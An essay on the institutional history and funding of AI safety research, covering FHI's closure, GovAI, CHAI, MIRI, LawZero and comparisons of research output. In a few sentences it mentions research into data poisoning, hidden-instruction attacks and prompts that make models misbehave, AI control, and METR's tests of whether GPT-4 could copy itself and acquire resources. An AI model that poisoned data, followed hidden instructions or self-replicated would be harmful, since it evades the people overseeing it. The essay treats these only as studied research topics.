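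In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford has given few reasons. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close FHI as a result. According to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him. The head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough. Most of the detailed evidence, including the evidence against FHI, therefore comes from its former staff.

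Critics outside Oxford objected to FHI's ideas. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, called its outlook a "noxious ideology". Torres had also found a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996. Bostrom published it in January 2023, with an apology, when he learned it was about to come out. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. FHI's reputation had already suffered from its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed in late 2022.

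The freeze began at least two years before either scandal, so neither can have caused it. The scandals may have made FHI harder to rescue, although the university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

Oxford University's Philosophy Faculty was open to AI research and large donors. In February 2021, while the freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was in force, the faculty launched an Institute for Ethics in AI with money from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. But being more conventional did not guarantee an institute's survival at Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute, founded there in 2018, published widely in philosophy and economics journals, and its former trainees went on to places such as MIT and Stanford. It closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its own account of its history.

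FHI's senior staff had discussed moving to the physics department, joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### The group that left

FHI's largest team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to set up the team, which worked on how governments and companies should control AI. Sandberg says that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions, but the immediate cause was that Dafoe was taking a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI could not remain an Oxford centre without him. The group had already considered independence because it expected less administration, and most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway.

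GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from around 30 a year earlier, with six more joining in January 2026. GovAI, once a team within FHI, is now slightly larger than all of FHI was at its peak. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. In April 2025 it moved its main office from Oxford to London.

These accounts give a rough check on the $300,000 per researcher-year assumed earlier. GovAI averaged 35 staff over the year and spent about $340,000 for each. But that money also paid for its three-month fellows, whose number it gives as 74 in one place and 81 in another. The fellows contributed around 20 person-years in total, and including them lowers the cost to about $216,000 per person-year. Many of the 35 staff were administrators, so the cost per researcher is higher than either figure suggests.

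GovAI still has a lot of administrative work, but it now controls and pays for that work itself. During 2025 it hired several operations staff, including two hiring specialists and an office manager, and it has since added a lawyer. Around 20% of its spending went on premises and equipment. GovAI at first relied on another charity for its legal and financial affairs, and it describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation.

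Leaving Oxford may not have caused GovAI's growth. ChatGPT appeared a year after the group left, and governments and donors became far more interested in AI governance. GovAI might have attracted the same money at Oxford, but it could hardly have hired 40 people there during a hiring freeze.

A donor can make it easier for a group to leave a university. The grant agreement could let unspent money follow the researchers to another employer if the university stops them from hiring for a set period, such as six months. A university may refuse this term, but the donor can get most of the same protection by paying in yearly instalments. Instalments also give the donor more power over the researchers, who can no longer count on the later payments.

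### A centre that fits its department

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) has had a much easier time. Open Philanthropy funded its launch in 2016 with $5.6 million, and the center is now ten years old.

Open Philanthropy wanted an academic centre for several reasons. Researchers curious about AI safety could learn about it more easily, and some would make a career of it. People already in the field could spend more time on it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help establish safety as a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy was still studying how new fields begin, but it had the impression that successful philanthropists very often paid for new academic centres. That is weak evidence, since philanthropists who failed to build a field may have paid for centres just as often.

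The choice of director may have mattered more than the choice of university. Stuart Russell co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was more focused on reducing risks from advanced AI. It also had good reason to think its money would make a difference, because Russell didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, most of his existing grants were already committed, and no other large donor seemed likely.

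Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant, which is unusual for a donor. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Spending was probably the harder condition to meet, since one adviser's good opinion was enough to meet the other. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so CHAI needed about $900,000 a year from elsewhere unless it spent the grant faster.

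The forecast's deadline was August 2018, and no result appears to be public. Later events suggest that CHAI eventually met both conditions. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. Good Ventures would be unlikely to have doubled its support if it had a low opinion of the centre. But the renewal came three years after the deadline, so it can't settle whether the forecast was right. The yearly amount is also only about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had thought CHAI could eventually spend.

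CHAI did bring people into the field. According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, and four students finished their doctorates. One became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, one joined DeepMind, one stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc, and Adam Gleave went to his non-profit, FAR.AI. CHAI also added three postdocs, four affiliated professors and two graduate students. Some of these people would have worked on safety without CHAI, and Gleave also had one of Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowships, so nobody can say how much of this the centre caused.

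Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan, two of the professors who helped launch CHAI, have moved on, Griffiths to Princeton in 2018 and Dragan to Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead work on AI safety. The centre carried on and was still hiring in February 2026, but it is harder to tell how secure it is. The 2021 renewal was for five years, so it should be ending about now, and there seems to have been no public announcement of another on the same scale. CHAI has also depended on Russell from the beginning and has not yet shown that it can replace him.

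CHAI probably fits Berkeley better than FHI fitted Oxford because CHAI's output resembles that of its department. Its students earn Berkeley doctorates, its papers appear at the usual machine learning conferences, and its director is a professor of computer science. By contrast, FHI's biologists and computer scientists answered to a philosophy faculty. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a donor can still ask whether a department would want a group's work without the gift.

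### When an independent institute changes its mind

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute in the 2011 exchange, has never answered to a university. It is 26 years old and has outlasted FHI, but it has largely given up the work that many of its donors gave money to support.

MIRI spent most of its history on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. In 2020 its leaders announced that the main research programme they had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 they put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. They now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI. The team that worked on MIRI's older mathematical questions left later that year. MIRI still does research, but much of it concerns how an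 international halt could work.

MIRI's leaders made this change because they lost confidence in the research, not because a host or funder forced them to. If they were right, continuing would have wasted their donors' money. Donors who gave to reduce the risk from AI by whatever means seemed best have little to complain about, but those who wanted the mathematics to continue had no way to insist on it. A tenured professor with the same interests could have kept going, though perhaps without a team.

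| Group | Home | Started | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Independent | 2000 | Open, but mainly works on policy and communication |
| FHI | Oxford | 2005 | Closed in 2024 |
| CSER | Cambridge | 2012 | Open, with a new director |
| CHAI | Berkeley | 2016 | Open, and hiring in February |
| GovAI | Oxford until 2021, then independent | 2017 | Open, with over 40 staff |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | 2018 | Closed in 2025 |

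Two of the five groups that started at universities have closed, and neither of the two that are now independent has. This is little evidence of a new group's odds, because both closures were at Oxford and the table leaves out small independent projects that folded before they became known outside the field.

A simple calculation shows what a university has to offer to be the safer home. An independent institute needs its funders to keep supporting it, while a university group needs both its funders and its host. Suppose that an institute has a 5% chance each year of losing its funding. It then has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If a university adds a 3% chance each year of closing the group, the figure falls to

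(0.95 × 0.97)^10 = 44%.

A university is safer only if its name and other funding sources cut the yearly risk of losing funding from 5% to about 2%. That is plausible for a centre that can win government grants and whose director's salary comes from the university. It is much less plausible for a group like FHI in 2019, which relied mainly on one donor and employed people the faculty would not have hired. These probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation counts an institute like MIRI as surviving even though its work has changed.

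### Dividing the work between a university and an outside employer

Some groups work inside a university but rely on another organisation for what the university does less well. Open Philanthropy gave a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), $250,000 to hire engineers for CHAI, having concluded from talking to professors and students that the centre would make more progress with more engineering help. BERI could hire them temporarily or permanently. At $300,000 per researcher-year, the grant would employ one engineer for ten months.

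BERI's help is small, but it deals with two of FHI's problems, slow hiring and rigid pay. It can't help a group whose university no longer wants it. BERI, a California charity, worked with FHI too but had no power to renew contracts at Oxford.

FAR.AI works in the opposite direction, as an institute that funds research in universities. It employs its own researchers and also gives money to academics and independent researchers from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to its *Grantmaking* page. That grant is nearly the same size as CHAI's 2021 renewal. One recipient of FAR.AI's funding, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, is studying several ways to attack AI systems, such as corrupting their training data or hiding instructions in the text they read. Another, Wenbo Guo of UC Santa Barbara, is building automated tests to find prompts that make a language model misbehave.

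This arrangement eases Open Philanthropy's shortage of people to assess technical research. FAR.AI's staff do similar research themselves, so they should be better than a general grantmaker at telling good proposals from fashionable ones. But part of the shortage remains. FAR.AI says it has too little capacity to evaluate open applications, so it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record. Nomination is quick but favours researchers the field already knows. FAR.AI plans to open calls for proposals to everyone.

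The recipients may also hesitate to criticise FAR.AI's research, since FAR.AI is now both their colleague and their funder. The money originally came from the donor that funds much of the rest of the field, so passing it through FAR.AI adds a second opinion on each project but doesn't make the academics less dependent on that donor.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) combines in-house staff and academic grants on a larger scale, with more than 100 technical staff and the £27 million Alignment Project. Its staff have access to models that few professors can study, and its grants support academics who would not move to a government institute. If ministers cut the programme, the professors would keep their posts, whereas most people at FHI did not keep theirs.

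But a government grant to a professor still has to pass through the university's administration, and a slow university can delay it, as Oxford delayed FHI's. The professors' safety work is also less secure than their jobs, because UK AISI is unlikely to repeat the programme in 2026.

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, an institute outside the university, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors and a team of about 15. He remained a professor at the Université de Montréal but gave up the scientific directorship of Mila, the large academic AI institute he had founded in Montreal, to lead LawZero's research. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could be used to check the actions of other AI systems.

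A project like LawZero's suits an institute because it needs engineers, large amounts of computing and many people following one plan. A university department would struggle to provide any of these, and doctoral students need their own projects to graduate. Bengio's academic reputation helps LawZero recruit and raise money, much as Oxford's name once helped FHI, but no university faculty can freeze LawZero's hiring. LawZero can also apply for academic-style grants, and has won one from the Alignment Project.

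LawZero depends heavily on Bengio. He is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and very few professors could raise $30 million for a new institute. If he left, LawZero would lose the benefit of his reputation, and it has no students to teach or university budget to fall back on. Running it also leaves him less time to supervise doctoral students, and the field will need many more of them if institutes like his are to find staff.

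## Which arrangement has produced better research?

Nobody has shown whether universities or institutes produce better AI safety research per dollar, and the few attempts to compare them measured different things. Some counted papers or citations. A funder asked experts to judge five results from one institute, and a doctoral student estimated how much academics contribute to safety without intending to work on it.

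### Why quality is hard to compare

Citation counts favour universities. Professors need to publish in journals and at conferences, where other researchers find and cite their work, while an institute can publish on a forum or write a private report for a government. Papers by company staff often attract citations because they describe a famous product. Experienced people also disagree about which safety work is valuable, and a useless paper can be cited as often as a crucial one.

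Researchers also move between employers, which makes it hard to credit their work to either side. *What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had more papers than any university, but elite universities were better connected to the rest of the field. Fewer than 10% of the authors had listed more than one employer, yet they made up over 60% of those who did most to link otherwise separate groups. Most of them had changed employers mid-career.

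The two doctoral students who built this map chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists, and asked readers to look for gaps. One reader replied that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that including such programmes would raise the total to 400 or 500. Fellows may also list the university where they are enrolled, so some of the work that made universities look central may have been done elsewhere.

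Some datasets partly define safety research by who did it. The dataset in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes safety-related papers from a list of organisations such as Anthropic, FAR.AI and CHAI. This is a sensible way to find papers, but it will miss work by professors who aren't on the list. Jacob Steinhardt complained that an earlier collection, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, included his own work on proving that a neural network will resist small changes to its input but left out closely related work from Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon.

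Company output is the hardest to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title, and found that the share of Anthropic's posts about safety was falling. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website, which the count had missed. Another noted that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so outsiders can't work out what share of their effort goes to safety.

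### FHI and the Singularity Institute, 2008–2010

The oldest direct comparison prompted the 2011 exchange. Kaj_Sotala wanted to know which institute would make better use of a donation, and counted only finished work, not fundraising or hiring successes.

| | FHI (Oxford) | Singularity Institute (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 journal articles | 15 papers of various kinds |
| Book chapters | 34 | None listed |
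| Citations of those papers | 59 | 1 |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Far fewer, not counted |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Far fewer, not counted |
| Online work | None listed | About a million words of essays; a forum with over a million visitors |
| Budget | About $711,000 for 2008–09 | $426,000 in 2008, $628,000 in 2009 |

Sotala found FHI's record much more impressive overall than the Singularity Institute's, though less focused on AI. FHI produced 3.7 times as many articles and chapters. It also had more money, but if its budget was about the same every year, its income was 1.35 times the Institute's average, so it still produced nearly three times as many per dollar.

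Several objections weaken that result. One article on drugs and other ways of improving human thinking accounted for 39 of FHI's 59 citations, and a draft of it had been online since 2006. Several people at FHI also worked mainly on subjects other than AI, so a donor who cared only about AI would have to discount its total heavily, but nobody worked out by how much.

FHI also got some of its work free. Its research associates were unpaid, and commenters mentioned that George Mason University paid Robin Hanson and an Oxford college paid Toby Ord. This makes FHI's output per dollar look better than its own staff could have managed. But universities have the advantage of attracting people whom somebody else pays, and FHI's donors benefited from it.

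A count of papers largely leaves out the Singularity Institute's main product, the Sequences, a million words of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that drew many readers to the new forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that people can cite an academic paper and be taken seriously, but conceded that citations might seem more important only because they are easier to count than converts. Sotala thought the essays might have had more impact than all the papers from both institutes, but Yudkowsky had stopped writing them by 2011, so a new donation would not have paid for more.

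### The 2016 review of MIRI

Five years later the Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, had turned to mathematical research, and Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. The money would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers at $250,000 to $375,000 each per year, a range that includes the $300,000 per researcher-year assumed earlier.

Open Philanthropy had trouble judging MIRI's work, so it asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It asked that the selection favor work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional hires might achieve. Four of the results dealt with how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has no time to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a system could reason reliably about programs like itself.

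Eight outside academics, seven professors and a graduate student, reviewed four of the results. They considered whether the arguments were reasonable and the results new, how hard the results were to get, and how much they added to the understanding of the mathematical problem. Open Philanthropy left it to four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, to judge whether the work would make AI safer and how far each result advanced MIRI's plan. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand that plan.

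Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on getting proof-checking software to reason about itself, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy described the five results as roughly what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant and gave MIRI $500,000, partly to recognise its early work explaining the alignment problem.

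A graduate student costs $58,000 a year, so one to three years of work would cost $58,000 to $174,000. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. The gap overstates MIRI's inefficiency, because the five results were only part of its output and came disproportionately from newer staff. The advisers also thought a supervised student would have done substantially better than an unsupervised one, so good supervision might have raised MIRI's output more than extra researchers would.

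MIRI's director, Nate Soares, had predicted much of this. He thought the most likely verdict was "meh" for three of the four results that went to outside reviewers. His forecasts appear with his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). But he gave the proof-checking paper, which did best, only a 10% chance of a good outside review.

Soares argued that MIRI had chosen problems that don't suit the usual methods of computer science, because others would neglect them. Some results made sense only together. The method in one paper respected logical relations between statements, such as two claims that can't both be true, while the method in another learned from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. The simplest ways of doing each were incompatible, and trying to combine them led MIRI to a more general method. In a note Soares attached, Yudkowsky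 added that the most useful safety ideas would probably have very simple cores, which a reviewer would think anyone could have found.

This defence is reasonable, but it makes MIRI's work very hard to test. If reviewers will be unimpressed whether or not MIRI is making progress, a poor review is weak evidence about its research, and a donor has to rely on MIRI's own opinion. Open Philanthropy accepted part of the point and said it was uncertain about the research direction as a whole.

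The fifth result was the more general method, called logical induction. No outside academic reviewed it in 2016 because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for secrecy. A year later, it received a very positive review from a machine learning researcher whom one of Open Philanthropy's advisers rated as outstanding. Open Philanthropy then committed $3.75 million over three years, and that one review was a major reason the yearly grant rose to two and a half times its previous size. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy now thought better of its technical work, though most of the advisers' arguments still left the funder sceptical of it.

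The episode is weak evidence about institutes in general, because Open Philanthropy never evaluated five results from a university group in the same way. It said that $500,000 a year was similar to what it expected to give strong academic researchers, but it was paying MIRI partly for things other than research. MIRI later gave up most of this work.

### How much do academics contribute without trying?

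Many academics study questions that matter for safety, such as how to make a system reliable, without ever calling it AI safety. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much this adds. Leech started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, about 84,000 to 103,000, and then estimated what share of their work was relevant:

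relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and CS is the share of that work that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share of AI work that deals with short-term safety directly. SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps to control much more advanced AI. Since SL appears in both terms, halving it halves the whole estimate. Someone who thinks making today's systems safer does nothing to help control future ones would set SL to zero, which would reduce the estimate of academia's contribution to zero.

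Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then

(0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.9%,

which is equivalent to 810 of 90,000 academics working on relevant problems full time.

Work that helps by accident is probably less useful than work aimed at the problem. Leech therefore cut its value by 80%, intending the discount to be harsh. In the example, the 810 academics would count as 162 dedicated safety researchers. For comparison, Leech cited a review of the field's work in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them dedicated to safety.

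| Discount on academic work | Equivalent dedicated researchers | Academia's share of all safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Leech's choice) | 162 | 60% |
| 90% | 81 | 42% |
| 94% | 49 | 31% |
| 98% | 16 | 13% |

Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, thought the discount should be much larger. He guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value, which implies a discount of about 94% in this example. He argued that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely solve its central problems. He also objected to Leech's examples. Leech had listed nine academic contributions over roughly two decades, then named two from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones that came to mind.

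Neither estimate compares universities with institutes. Leech counted FHI and CHAI as dedicated safety groups, although both belonged to universities, and guessed that about a third of dedicated work happened at universities. If that guess is right, and academics produced all of the remaining 30% of Shlegeris's total, universities would have hosted about 53% of safety work by value, even on the sceptical view. The disagreement was about researchers' motivation. A professor who wants to work on safety counts as dedicated, and a donor can choose to fund that professor instead of an average one.

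Donors also can't tell from the size of academia's existing contribution what more money would add. Universities already pay for most of the work Leech counted, and it would continue without any gift. Leech, who declared a conflict of interest as a doctoral student, concluded only that the field was less neglected than its supporters believed.

### Recent counts of papers

Leech also expected academia to do a growing share of safety research. Later counts broadly agree, though their results depend on how they define safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

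*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* defines "safety and reliability" broadly, as any technical or policy research on reducing harm from AI or making models more reliable, so studies of bias and privacy counted. An OpenAI model sorted the papers by title and abstract. Each institution got credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper. By this count, the paper credits the universities with 438 safety papers and the companies with 255.

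| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share | 12% | 17% |
| Average citations, all generative AI papers | 22 | 78 |

The universities wrote more papers, but other researchers cited the companies' papers much more often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more safety citations than any of the six universities. After adjusting for differences in topic, Strauss and colleagues found that company papers were also more likely to be among the most cited 1%.

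The citation totals are sensitive to gaps in the data. The main database held no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected those from the company's website. They also found that their data lacked about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Adding that paper would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research by 73%. The comparison also leaves out non-profit institutes, which are the main alternative for a donor who doesn't want to fund a company.

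A narrower count covers every paper accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Using titles and abstracts, a language model labelled 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety. It put work on fairness, and most work on truthfulness, in other categories. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The specialist safety organisations and their funders are linked to a shrinking share of safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did, or 16%, even though a university paper counts as linked if it acknowledges a funder such as Open Philanthropy. The true share is somewhat higher, because a search of affiliations and acknowledgements misses some links. But most of the growth in papers came from other researchers, many of them presumably at universities.

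The ranking of individual organisations depends on how papers are credited. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers, slightly fewer than MATS with 48, but had at least one author on 107. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026) found in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* that, in AI research as a whole, universities and companies co-write papers less often than they would if authors chose partners at random.

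Counting conference papers can also miss areas in which institutes lead. Redwood Research did much to establish AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is working against its users. The conference count included only nine papers on AI control in eight years.

### Where three influential ideas came from

Another way to compare employers is to choose work that turned out to matter and see who did it. The table does this for interpretability, training AI systems from human judgements, and testing models. It leaves out many important steps.

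| Year | Step | Where the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | |
| 2009 | Creating an input that strongly activates one part of a network | Université de Montréal |
| 2013 | Picturing what each layer of an image classifier responds to | New York University |
| 2020 | Tracing how small groups of parts work together in an image classifier | OpenAI |
| 2021 | Applying a similar approach to small language models | Anthropic |
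| 2023 | Splitting a language model's activity into more understandable features | A small group with ties to EleutherAI, MATS and Apollo Research; Anthropic |
| **Learning from human judgements** | | |
| 2000 | Inferring goals from behaviour | Berkeley |
| 2009 | Training a system with a person's live feedback | University of Texas at Austin |
| 2017 | Training a system on people's choices between pairs of short clips | OpenAI and DeepMind |
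| 2022 | Using such choices to make a language model follow instructions | OpenAI |
| 2023 | A simpler way to train on the same kind of choices | Stanford |
| **Testing models** | | |
| 2020 | A widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects | Berkeley and other universities |
| 2021 | A test of whether models repeat common falsehoods | Oxford and OpenAI |
| 2023 | Checking before release whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources | The non-profit now called METR |
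| 2025 | Measuring models by the length of the tasks they can finish | METR |

In the first two areas, universities supplied the early ideas, and companies then made them work on large models. That fits the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which early research is better done in universities and later research by employers. But companies also had far more computing power, and a university group with enough chips might have taken some of the later steps.

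The history of interpretability partly supports Steven Byrnes's 2022 argument that Chris Olah's teams had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The 2023 step is more mixed evidence, because the small group published its version about three weeks before Anthropic did, and both built on a technique that university neuroscientists had developed in the 1990s. Anthropic then applied the technique to one of its commercial models, which no outsider could have done.

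Non-profits did best at testing models. METR could test GPT-4 only because OpenAI gave it early access, but a company's tests of its own product would have been less credible. Universities wrote many of the standard tests, which depend more on clever questions than on access to unreleased models. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the 57-subject test MMLU, was then a doctoral student at Berkeley with an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship.

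The table has a serious bias, because it includes only ideas that succeeded. A university that produced one of these ideas and a thousand useless papers looks as good in it as an institute that produced one idea and ten useless papers. People also disagree about whether all of these ideas helped with safety. Training on human judgements made language models much more useful as products, and some critics think it brought dangerous systems closer.

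### Evidence from other sciences

Biomedical research offers a much better controlled comparison, though it doesn't compare universities with institutes. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy American research charity. HHMI funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time, and lets them change direction. Its first review is fairly lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets time to wind down. An ordinary NIH grant usually lasts three to five years, funds a plan the scientist has already described, and is hard to renew without results.

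HHMI chooses excellent scientists, who would probably do well on any grant. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied mainly on NIH funding. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as field, age and earlier publications, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI's choices. They then compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment, which removes any fixed difference in ability.

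HHMI's support raised the number of papers by about 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by about 96%, so a paper was on average about 1.4 times as likely to reach that top 1%. The investigators also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, and their topics changed more. One would expect these results if secure money leads people to take more risks.

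The result probably applies to the design of academic grants. A donor who trusts a professor's judgement could promise five years of flexible support instead of paying for a fixed two-year project. The result applies less well to large numbers of average researchers, because HHMI chose its investigators from a small elite. HHMI also gave them more money than most of their peers had, so flexibility may not explain the whole effect. Citations are a better guide to quality in biology than in a field where people disagree about which problems matter.

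HHMI combines features of both routes. It employs its investigators, but they stay in their university laboratories and choose their own topics. A funder could support AI safety researchers in the same way. The researchers would keep their students, and the funder could stop paying if the work went badly, which it can't do with an endowed chair.

Permanent job security seems to have weaker effects. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues followed economists who had passed through leading departments and found that both their output and their share of highly cited papers peaked around tenure, then fell for a decade. A 2025 study of about 12,000 American academics, led by Giorgio Tripodi, found that output held up after tenure in laboratory sciences but fell in fields such as mathematics. It also found that professors did more novel work after tenure but wrote fewer highly cited papers. Neither study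 compared tenured academics with similar people without tenure, so age and new duties could explain part of the decline.

There is little research on chairs themselves. In Quebec, Reza Mirnezami and Catherine Beaudry matched chairholders with similar scientists and found that those with Canada Research Chairs published more. The government funds these chairs for renewable terms of five or seven years, so they resemble HHMI appointments more than permanent endowments. An endowed chair may add little security for someone who already has tenure, in which case its main benefit to research is probably the money for students and equipment.

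The evidence on staffed institutes is mostly historical. J. Rogers Hollingsworth studied major biomedical discoveries of the twentieth century and found that the Rockefeller Institute in New York made an exceptional number of them. He credited its small size, the contact between scientists from different fields, and leaders who could recognise good work. Rockefeller also had a large endowment and could hire some of the best scientists. A new safety institute can copy its structure, but would still have to find leaders with the same judgement.
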